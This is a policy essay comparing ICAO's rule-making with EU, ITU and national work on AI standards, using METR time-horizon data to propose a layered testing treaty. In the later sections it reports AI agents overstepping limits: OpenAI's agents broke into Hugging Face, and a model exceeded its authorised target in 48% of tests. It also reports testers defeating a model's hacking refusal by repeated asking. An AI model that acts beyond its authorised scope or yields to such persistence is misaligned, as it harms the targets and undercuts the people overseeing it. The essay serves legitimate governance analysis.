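The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to frontier models as such. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". This shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities, who have to show that the company's system breaks the law.

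CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and then a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the complexity of the subject, the organisations' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international work.

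In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the development of standards. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

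EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. Its draft went out for consultation in October 2025, 29 months after the Commission's request, and the final version was published nine months later, in July 2026. As at ICAO, expert drafting took most of the time, so skipping a final vote can save relatively little. Providers could rely on the standard for the presumption of conformity from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's briefing described the other standards as still under development that month.

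CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into verifiable processes. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An auditor can ask the company for its written procedure for checking training data and for records showing that staff followed it. But the auditor would need standards on accuracy and data quality to decide whether the software is accurate enough to sell, and those standards were not finished.

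Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

The Commission first proposed that the rules start only once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The final law has fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU only delayed the rules and left the Act's excessive demands in place. But a fixed date at least prevents a standards committee from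 postponing a law indefinitely, which the American law on lithium batteries allowed ICAO to do.

### A code in nine months

The AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models and called for a code of practice to help developers meet them. Work began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of about 1,000 participants. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote successive drafts and took comments on each. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after work began and ten weeks after the legal deadline. The participants did not vote on it, but the Commission and the member states then had to assess whether it was adequate.

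OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties behind the code became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

The code is voluntary, and only a formal standard can give a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. If it did so in January 2027, and the drafters kept to the pace of EN 18286, the first standard would appear in March 2030.

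### Benchmarks and joint tests

In 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, issued a recommendation on benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in August 2021, so the recommendation took at most about four years. The ITU can approve a technical recommendation after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a substantial objection. Its recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, and this one sets no score that a model must reach before release.

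National AI institutes have moved faster still by running tests before agreeing on a standard. About ten of them, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed a network that first met in November 2024. By then, experts from three of the institutes had led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1, covering general knowledge, several languages and the model's tendency to invent facts. A second exercise followed in early 2025. In July 2025 the institutes reported on a third, which tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

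In the third exercise, the institutes focused on how to test agents and did not treat the scores as judgments of the models. Laboratories can get different results from the same model because they translate a question differently or give an agent more attempts. The packaging committee for lithium batteries had the same difficulty with its heating tests. The exercises can expose such problems within months, but they do not require developers to act on the results. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

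### Machine learning in aviation's own systems

Aviation bodies are also trying to write standards for AI in aircraft and air traffic control. Engineers normally certify aviation software by tracing each part of the program back to a written requirement. A machine-learning system learns much of its behaviour from data, so a particular response may not trace back to any written requirement.

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint working group on the problem. Regulators take part as well as companies. The head of the AI programme at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) represents the agency there, according to a speaker's biography published by ICAO. In 2021 the group published a list of concerns about existing methods, but its main standard, a process for developing and certifying these systems,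 was still a draft in 2025.

EASA has taken almost as long, although it does not need agreement from the rest of the world. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and a second in May 2023. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications to put the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules (EASA, 2026). In June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on guidance covering further AI techniques and more advanced automation. A second set of proposals, to apply the framework in each field of aviation, was due in 2026 (Bailey, 2025). EASA's plan for this work lists rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, ground equipment, drones and aerodromes, among others. ICAO faced a similar task with remotely piloted aircraft.

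EASA makes the problem manageable by requiring applicants to describe a system's intended function and operating conditions, and to supply evidence that it performs safely under those conditions. The amount of evidence depends on the risk. If people fully and independently check everything a tool produces, the tool may not need its own approval. A tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft can meet these requirements more easily than a frontier model, whose users can ask it for almost anything.

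Even this narrower approach is disputed. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA says that "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for such uses. Taken literally, this would exclude large language models.

ICAO is at an earlier stage. It held webinars on AI in 2023 and 2024, and states brought papers on it to the 2025 Assembly. Singapore and Thailand submitted *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025), with Canada, China and South Korea as co-sponsors. The five states wanted the Council to study current uses of AI, have ICAO's panels examine the effects on their own fields, and start work on a circular or manual. They argued that guidance would encourage states to follow similar approaches early "without regulatory pressure".

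The United Arab Emirates focused on how aviation authorities themselves use AI, for instance to analyse safety data or automate inspections. In ICAO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Standardized and Enhanced Aviation Oversight*, it offered to host and pay for a seminar in 2026 that would consider whether ICAO needs an expert group on AI. The results could inform preparations for the next Assembly, normally due in 2028.

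Neither paper asked for a Standard, so even full approval by the Assembly would have led only to studies, meetings and guidance. If a state had proposed a Standard there, it could have been adopted in late 2027 at the earliest, by ICAO's estimate. This caution may do little harm while AI in aviation mostly advises people, but it shows that ICAO's members had not yet agreed on what an AI standard for their industry should contain.

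### Procedures before limits

Bodies writing AI standards have tended to finish management procedures first. The best-known standard from SC 42 and the first from JTC 21 both deal with management, and the White House Accord also begins with companies' internal controls. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the quality management draft had overtaken a draft on how AI systems keep logs in reaching consultation. The gap was a few weeks, but a year later only the management standard had been published.

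National policies show a similar imbalance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether developers comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

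Procedures are easier to agree on because companies have used similar ones for decades. ICAO's quick decisions on batteries and aircraft tracking likewise relied on existing remedies. Governments can also accept a rule requiring companies to assess risks even if they disagree about how large those risks are.

Technical work is not always slow, though. The ITU published its benchmarking recommendation and the institutes ran their tests without having to decide what counts as a pass, which seems to be the hard part. The AI Act does set a technical threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. But legislators chose that number, and exceeding it triggers extra duties without forbidding anything. A global AI body could therefore probably publish test methods fairly soon, but take much longer to agree on what result should keep a model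 off the market.

### Are small groups faster?

The code of practice suggests that speed depends more on letting a few people write the text than on limiting who can comment. About 1,000 participants could comment, but thirteen people decided what to do with the comments. They also had a legal deadline, which they missed by weeks. JTC 21 missed its deadlines by much longer, but it had to win national bodies' support for detailed standards in ten areas. The code's drafters had a different subject and could leave more open, so it is unclear how much of their speed came from the size of the group.

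JTC 21's own small drafting group is a better test of whether having fewer decision-makers speeds up standard-setting, because the committee and the subject stayed the same. A year after CEN and CENELEC announced the group, they had not published any of the six delayed drafts as standards. EN 18286 was already about to go out for consultation when they announced the group, so it does not count as the group's success. EASA is further evidence that having fewer decision-makers does not guarantee speed when the technical questions are new. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be smaller than JTC 21, but it has not yet produced a standard.

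Small groups also make it harder for outsiders to see who influenced a text. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation yet in European AI standardisation. Even so, after questions about the committee's transparency and mix of experts, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, received a complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026. People who already distrust an open committee are unlikely to trust a smaller one that skips the final vote.

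### What the code leaves to companies

The code of practice sets specific time limits for paperwork, so an inspector could check by date whether a developer has met them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes through the code measure by measure. A developer must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must also review the framework every 12 months and keep old versions of the model's documentation for ten years.

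The code is much less specific about danger. Each company defines its own risk levels and its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", but can choose the methods. If a risk fails its criteria, the company must withhold or restrict the model until it has reduced the risk. So if two developers found that their models gave novices the same amount of help with a pathogen, one could release its model while the other withheld it, each following its own framework. The AI Office can challenge weak criteria, but the code sets no common limit for it to apply.

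ICAO also prefers broad requirements. Vagueness is not always a fault, because a duty to use state-of-the-art tests can stay current when a named test becomes too easy. But ICAO's performance requirements specify the result, whereas the code lets developers choose much of it.

Some of the time saved in drafting has since gone into interpretation. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret just one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The study offers a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarifying. Clear instructions on that commitment came about 25 months after the code's first meeting, roughly as long as ICAO's official process takes.

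The code was therefore written quickly partly because it is vague, but a slower process does not guarantee precision. ISO/IEC 42001 went through a slower, more formal process and also leaves companies to set their own objectives.

### The case for slow, formal bodies

Defenders of formal standards bodies can reply that their texts reach far more countries and companies. CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members (Euronews, 2025), which must follow common rules for turning European standards into national ones. EN 18286 has already spread beyond the EU. BSI, Britain's standards body, published it in July 2026, and its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) recommends it to any organisation that wants to manage AI risks. A British company can use the same procedures at home and in the EU.

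A widely accepted standard also reduces confusion. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, point to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. They find that companies do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Several small groups each publishing standards quickly would add to this confusion.

This argument works well for standards that thousands of companies will use, such as those on hiring software. It is weaker for frontier models, because very few companies develop them and most of the leading American ones signed the EU's code within weeks. The formal route would matter more for developers that didn't sign and for countries that want a say in the rules. Wide adoption also has limited value if the text is too general to settle the important question. The EU already had an international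 management standard available when it needed one for the AI Act, but it still spent more than three years obtaining another.

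## How a consensus body could keep up with AI

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, and a standard takes *T* months from first draft to the day states must apply it. In that time the measure grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*. If it doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years. ICAO decided to require collision avoidance equipment roughly seven years after the United States did, and over seven years the same measure would grow about 16,000-fold.

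On 20 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest published estimate, that the length of the tasks leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The range of four to seven months that the UN's scientific panel gave in July therefore already looks slow.

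| Time to write the standard | Growth with doubling every 6 months | Growth with doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 5 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2 years | 16-fold | about 100-fold |
| 7 years | about 16,000-fold | about 10 million-fold |

METR calls its measure the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks in its older collection and timed them. METR then ran each AI agent six times on every task and fitted a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

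Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one working week. The horizon measures how long the tasks would take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. Most of the older tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

### Why the sum is not a forecast

If the length of task a model can do started at one working week and grew 10 million-fold, the model could do a task that takes a person about 200,000 years. Nobody could set such a task, so the formula can't predict what AI will do in 2033. It illustrates a standard's exposure, which is how much its subject could change while its text stays the same.

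The two-year figure also needs careful interpretation, because a model with a time horizon 100 times longer is not 100 times more capable, let alone more dangerous by that factor. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that getting from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

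The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, varied how METR's analysis treats the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But even a small error in the doubling time has a large effect on projected growth. If the true doubling time were 10% longer than 3.6 months, growth over two years would be 67-fold; if it were 10% shorter, growth would be 170-fold.

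Models also do worse in ordinary work than on tidy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' own data to compare the two. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. If that gap stayed constant, models would reach a given level in real work about a year and a half after reaching it on the benchmark, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

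METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

The rate could also rise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic in October and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI's contribution to the research. The study used a different index from the time horizon, but if the time horizon also began to double twice as fast, every 1.8 months, it would grow about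 10,000-fold in two years instead of 100-fold.

These uncertainties affect some parts of a standard much more than others. A duty to test models before release makes sense at any level of capability, whereas a named test with a pass mark may be useless within a year. If a body puts both in one text, it has to reopen the duty whenever the test becomes outdated. It would do better to put them in separate texts, each with its own amendment procedure.

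### How ICAO shortens the wait

Some ICAO standards are already performance-based, meaning that they fix only the result, so ICAO need not amend them for every new product. Its distress-tracking rule, for example, requires a position report every minute but lets manufacturers decide what equipment sends it. This wording keeps a rule current but does not ensure that the equipment is available, which is why ICAO still had to delay the requirement. A rule that a model must not help novices make a pathogen could outlast many generations of models, provided that somebody can measure how much help a model gives.

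ICAO also moves detail into manuals, such as the Technical Instructions, which limit the batteries that passengers may carry. ICAO guidance explains how the limits combine. For instance, a passenger may bring one large power bank and one large spare battery if the airline approves both. Governments had to agree only once, in Annex 18, that states must follow the Technical Instructions. The Assembly resolution that the United States wanted to revise in 2022 even lets the Council act on properly verified technical specifications without consulting states. States should still get at least 30 days' notice, according to the text in the American paper.

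ICAO issued the power bank limits of March 2026 through an expedited amendment. It published them as a three-page addendum to its *Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air* (2026) rather than waiting for the manual's next edition.

The process took about five months from the panel's meeting, and METR's measure would grow 2.6-fold in that time. Few AI rules would be as simple as a limit of two power banks per passenger, but an AI body could copy the way ICAO split the subject. ICAO banned recharging power banks on board but only recommended against using them to charge other devices.

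Treating a change as accepted unless a majority of states objects saves time at the end of the longer process. A majority can also reject one provision without holding up the rest. When ICAO (2024) announced changes to its helicopter rules, disapproval by a majority would have stopped only the parts that majority rejected. ICAO (2024) set the same condition for an amendment linked to distress tracking.

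An AI body could use this rule to avoid waiting for about a hundred governments to ratify each change. But the majority test would be a poor guide to real agreement, because so few countries have frontier developers. If the United States objected and 150 governments said nothing, the change would formally take effect but cover very few of the models it was meant for. The body could also let a smaller group of states with frontier developers block a change, but that would give those states a veto over rules for their own companies.

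Some of ICAO's waiting time comes from habit. The Council of the EU notes that ICAO's Council meets three times a year but by established practice adopts standards at its winter session. It can make exceptions, and an amendment on safety management was due for adoption at the June 2025 session. An AI body that adopted rules at all three sessions would cut the wait after a missed meeting from a year to about four months. It would also have to drop ICAO's limit of one amendment per annex per year, at least for the annex on testing.

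### Dates that states could not meet

ICAO can adopt a rule before everyone is ready to apply it, then postpone the applicability date if they need longer. It postponed the date for distress tracking more than once. The first postponement followed a survey of preparedness, according to Aviation Today (2020), and ICAO told Aviation Week that countries could not "realistically enforce the original deadline".

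Every such change takes a formal amendment. The United States complained about this to the 2022 Assembly in two papers with almost the same text, one of them filed under innovation and co-sponsored by Thailand. It suspected that ICAO was misjudging how hard some rules would be to carry out, and it listed features that could identify them early:

- The rule crosses several annexes or expert panels.
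- It needs new or changed equipment.
- It depends on a tool that nobody has built yet.
- It involves companies that aviation authorities may not regulate.
- Its cost exceeds a set threshold.

A worldwide duty to test frontier models would have at least two of these features. Some of the tests do not exist, and many governments have no authority over the developers. The duty could also be expensive, since testing requires expert staff and a lot of computing power.

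The United States suggested that ICAO could start such rules as Recommended Practices, revise them with experience, and only then make them Standards. ICAO could also replace one broad Standard with several narrow ones that apply at different dates, and ask states in the consultation letter which steps depend on which others. This approach would suit AI well. A standards body could recommend a test of biological knowledge in the first year and make it compulsory in the second, without waiting for a test of human oversight. The drawback is that a developer could ignore the recommendation for a year, during which AI could change a lot.

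The American papers did not solve the problem. In 2026 the items before ICAO's Council still included "SARPs Applicability Dates Challenges", according to the Council of the EU.

An AI body could avoid some of these amendments by tying the date to an event. For example, a test might become compulsory three months after two independent laboratories got the same result with it. If the work ran late, the date would move without an amendment. But a government that wanted more time could keep disputing the laboratories' results, so the rule would also need a final date, after which the body would use the best test available.

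### Expiry dates, reviews and replaceable tests

An expiry date forces governments to review a rule. EU countries form their common positions on ICAO standards under a decision of March 2023 that applied only for a limited period. Officials reviewed how often the EU had used it up to June 2025. That October the European Commission submitted its *Proposal for a Council Decision amending Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025), and the EU extended the decision on 15 December, according to the Council of the EU (2026). However, a rule with an expiry date can lapse because governments can't agree on a replacement. For AI, it would be safer to put expiry dates on individual tests and make the duty to test permanent.

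Scheduled review is gentler because the old rule stays in force while people debate the new one. The interval matters more for AI than for aviation, because a measure that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold between annual reviews but only 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. Hassabis's proposal to update tests about every quarter therefore looks well matched to the current rate of growth.

AI tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). A standard that named one of these tests could no longer distinguish Astra from a much stronger successor. METR also warned on 8 May 2026 that its task collection could not reliably measure time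 horizons above 16 hours, and it published results from a harder collection about six months later.

A legal text can allow for this by referring to whichever test is on a current list, or it can do without a fixed score. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that depends on the rate of progress. The company meets it when AI plausibly causes overall capabilities to advance at twice their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. More capable models can't make this kind of threshold obsolete, but measuring the rate still requires reliable tests.

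### A framework with annexes

The Chicago Convention is a framework with annexes that ICAO can amend without new ratifications. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a similar structure for AI at the UN, with one framework and six annexes. The first annex would be a common way to evaluate frontier models, which regulators and the UN's scientific panel would develop together. It would include shared risk categories and thresholds for what developers must disclose.

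Camelli and de Mooij argue that complex fields such as climate change and pandemic preparedness advanced only when states brought scattered initiatives into one framework, but the 13 separate agreements on terrorism are a counterexample. The plan puts frontier testing in the same package as a declaration on online information and guidelines for governments' own use of AI. If states had to settle all six annexes together, disagreement over the most contentious one could delay the most urgent, so each annex should be able to start on its own.

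The choice of forum is a bigger problem. Camelli and de Mooij want the Global Dialogue to develop the framework over its first two sessions, but as they point out, the UN set up the Dialogue to discuss issues, not to negotiate treaties. It also gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget. States would need to start a separate negotiation, or have a smaller group write the annex and open it to others later.

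### One duty in four layers

The devices could work together, for example, in a duty to test frontier models before wide use. Each layer would contain only what its decision-makers can keep up to date.

| Layer | What it fixes | Who can change it | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The duty, the dangers it covers, and the powers of the other layers | Member states, by ratification | Years |
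| Technical annex | Which models count, and the highest acceptable result for each danger | The body's council, unless a majority of states objects | 4 to 12 months |
| List of tests | The tasks, the tools a model may use, and the number of attempts | An expert group | Weeks |
| National rules | Access to models, enforcement and temporary restrictions | Each regulator | Days |

The treaty would oblige each state to stop its developers from putting a frontier model into wide use until an independent evaluator had tested it. States would have to define wide use. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to reach all paying ChatGPT users within days. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so testing that began with the limited release could finish after the model was in wide use. States would also have to decide whether heavy use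 inside the company counts. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can speed up the development of its successors before the public sees them, but companies would resist a rule that covered their own research.

The annex would define frontier models. A definition that moves with the technology would stay useful longer than a fixed number. For instance, it could cover any model that at least matches the best public model of 12 months earlier on the current list of tests. The annex would also set the limits in terms of performance. For biology, it might require that novices using the model not complete a defined set of laboratory steps significantly more often than novices using an ordinary search engine.

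Experts could then change how to measure a danger but not how much of it is acceptable. The two are hard to separate, though. If the experts let a model make ten attempts at a break-in instead of one, more models will succeed, which in effect makes the limit stricter. One solution is to let such changes apply at once but require the council to confirm, within two months, any that would put a model already on sale over the limit.

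National regulators would do most of the daily work and wouldn't have to wait for the body to act. Before ICAO acted, airlines and regulators had tightened their power bank rules and Europe's aviation regulator had issued a safety bulletin, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO adopts new restrictions on lithium battery power banks* (2026). An AI regulator could likewise restrict a model for a few weeks, tell its counterparts why, and let the expert group decide whether all regulators should do the same.

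Suppose a South Korean developer tells its regulator on 1 May that it wants to release a model on 1 June. The model counts as a frontier model, so the regulator runs the listed tests and has the results by 15 May. The model passes in biology. Under the annex's cybersecurity limit, a model must not be able to break into a well-defended company network on its own. The listed test uses weaker networks, and the new model breaks into all of them. Two earlier models also did this but later failed against better defences, so the result does not show whether the new model is over the limit.

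The regulator reports this to the expert group, which has a harder test in reserve and puts it on the list on 25 May. Until the result arrives, the regulator allows the developer to supply only customers it has checked. The harder test takes another two weeks. If the model stays within the limit, the developer releases it to the public around 10 June, and regulators elsewhere accept the result without repeating the test. If the model exceeds the limit, the restriction stays until better safeguards bring it under. The treaty and the annex do not change at any point.

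A reserve test makes this timetable possible, because a new test usually takes much longer than a few weeks to write. OpenAI was fairly quick: its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September it had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI was testing its own models for a failure it had just seen, while an international group would also have to show that other laboratories could get the same results. METR's broader collection took months to replace.

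The layers speed up amendments, but experts would still have to agree on an initial set of limits, which has been the slow part both at ICAO and in Europe's work on AI standards. Regulators could use the list of tests before the treaty exists, much as national AI institutes already run joint exercises, but nobody could make a developer in another country take part.

### Where the design could fail

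The duties could be too vague. A treaty that requires "appropriate" testing and leaves the limits for later would give the expert group nothing to measure against, and companies would set their own limits, as they do under the EU's code of practice. Even a fairly precise threshold can cause disputes. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Governments with rival developers would have stronger motives to disagree. The annex would therefore have to specify who decides, by what date, and what happens if they cannot agree.

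Experts who can change a test within weeks would also have a lot of power, and outsiders may be unable to check their work. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, and publishing such details could make the race more dangerous. But much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

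METR negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. An international group would need at least the same right. It could also show the full evidence to a second team of regulators, from countries without a stake in the developer, who would publish whether they agreed. ICAO has another check, because its Air Navigation Commission can depart from its panels' advice. The Commission did so over the battery ban, and it endorsed the power bank limits only "with some revisions", according to ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*. An AI body likewise needs a higher authority that can overrule its experts in either direction. Ordinary changes should not have to wait for that authority, or the experts could no longer act quickly.

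Many states could not keep up with standards that changed every few weeks, because they already struggle with ICAO's yearly changes. Before the distress-tracking requirement took effect, very few aviation authorities had written the one-minute rule into their regulations, according to Aviation Today's *Keeping Track of GADSS*. AI expertise and equipment are even more concentrated. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN report that found more than 150 countries have none of the computing hubs used for AI work.

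This is less serious than it looks for the testing duty, because only regulators with a frontier developer in their country would have to run the latest tests. The others would mainly need to receive and act on the results. National laws could also refer to the current list of tests, so parliaments would not have to vote each time it changed. Some parliaments will dislike handing that power to foreign experts. They could keep the right to reject a new test within a fixed period if they notified the other members, as states do when they file differences with ICAO.

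The hardest problem is that models may outgrow tests faster than anyone can write them. METR's method depends on knowing how long a task takes a person. An expert can still do a task that takes a week. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a task at the limit of what models can do will take a person about ten weeks by November 2027. By early 2028 it will take about 3.6 months, so the horizon will double in the time one person needs to attempt one task. METR already relies mostly on estimated human times in its new collection, and it has only a few tasks that require judgment. Those tasks matter a great deal for questions such as whether people still control automated research.

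Some tests don't require timing how long a person takes to do the same task. A tester can see whether a model broke into a network, for example. For abilities that nobody can measure soon enough, the treaty would need a default, and the obvious one follows ICAO's temporary battery ban. If the listed test has expired and the group has no replacement, regulators would treat the model as over the limit until someone shows that it is not. Developers would then have a strong reason to help write better tests, because delay would cost them sales, but also to lobby for easy ones. If a country's leading company could not release its best model only because an international committee had run out of tests, the government would be tempted to ignore the rule or leave the treaty. Blocking only the dangerous use would reduce that temptation.

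## Where AI differs from aviation

An AI body could copy ICAO's procedures, speed them up and still fail, because ICAO's standards rely on three conditions that its procedures did not create. Governments can find an aircraft and stop it. They have a workable line between civil and military flying. Pilots and airlines report many of their own mistakes. All three conditions are weaker for AI, and there are some models that nobody can find and stop.

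### Finding and stopping a model

The Chicago Convention, formally the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), makes one government responsible for each aircraft on an international flight. Article 17 gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it, and Article 18 bars it from being registered in more than one state. The aircraft must display its registration marks and carry its certificates, its crew's licences and a log book. A scheduled airline needs permission from each state it flies over or into. Some other flights may cross a border without permission, but the state they fly over can order them to land, and its officials can then search the aircraft and inspect its documents.

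Governments can have even more control over a closed model, whose parameters stay on computers that the developer controls. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide within about a day of receiving the American export order of 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX took three days and many separate national decisions.

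With an open-weight model, this control ends on the day of release. If a regulator finds a week later that the model gives detailed help with a pathogen, it can make the company take down the download page. But it can't delete the copies people have already saved, and it may not know who has them. Any of those people can rename the model, remove its safeguards and run it in another country. Unlike an aircraft, a copy has no nationality, carries no documents and never has to land where officials could inspect it.

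In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the loss of control over a model as permanent once its parameters are released. Monitoring users, banning them and filtering their requests all require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but anyone with the parameters can often reverse it. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

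### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long governments can restrict a new ability before it becomes available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

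AISI made a similar comparison of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later one. Epoch AI also estimated the average lag in general ability since January 2026.

| Ability | Date of estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General, American models only (Raschka) | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
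| General (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The 93-day lag is about as long as ICAO gives states to comment on a draft, but it may slightly understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

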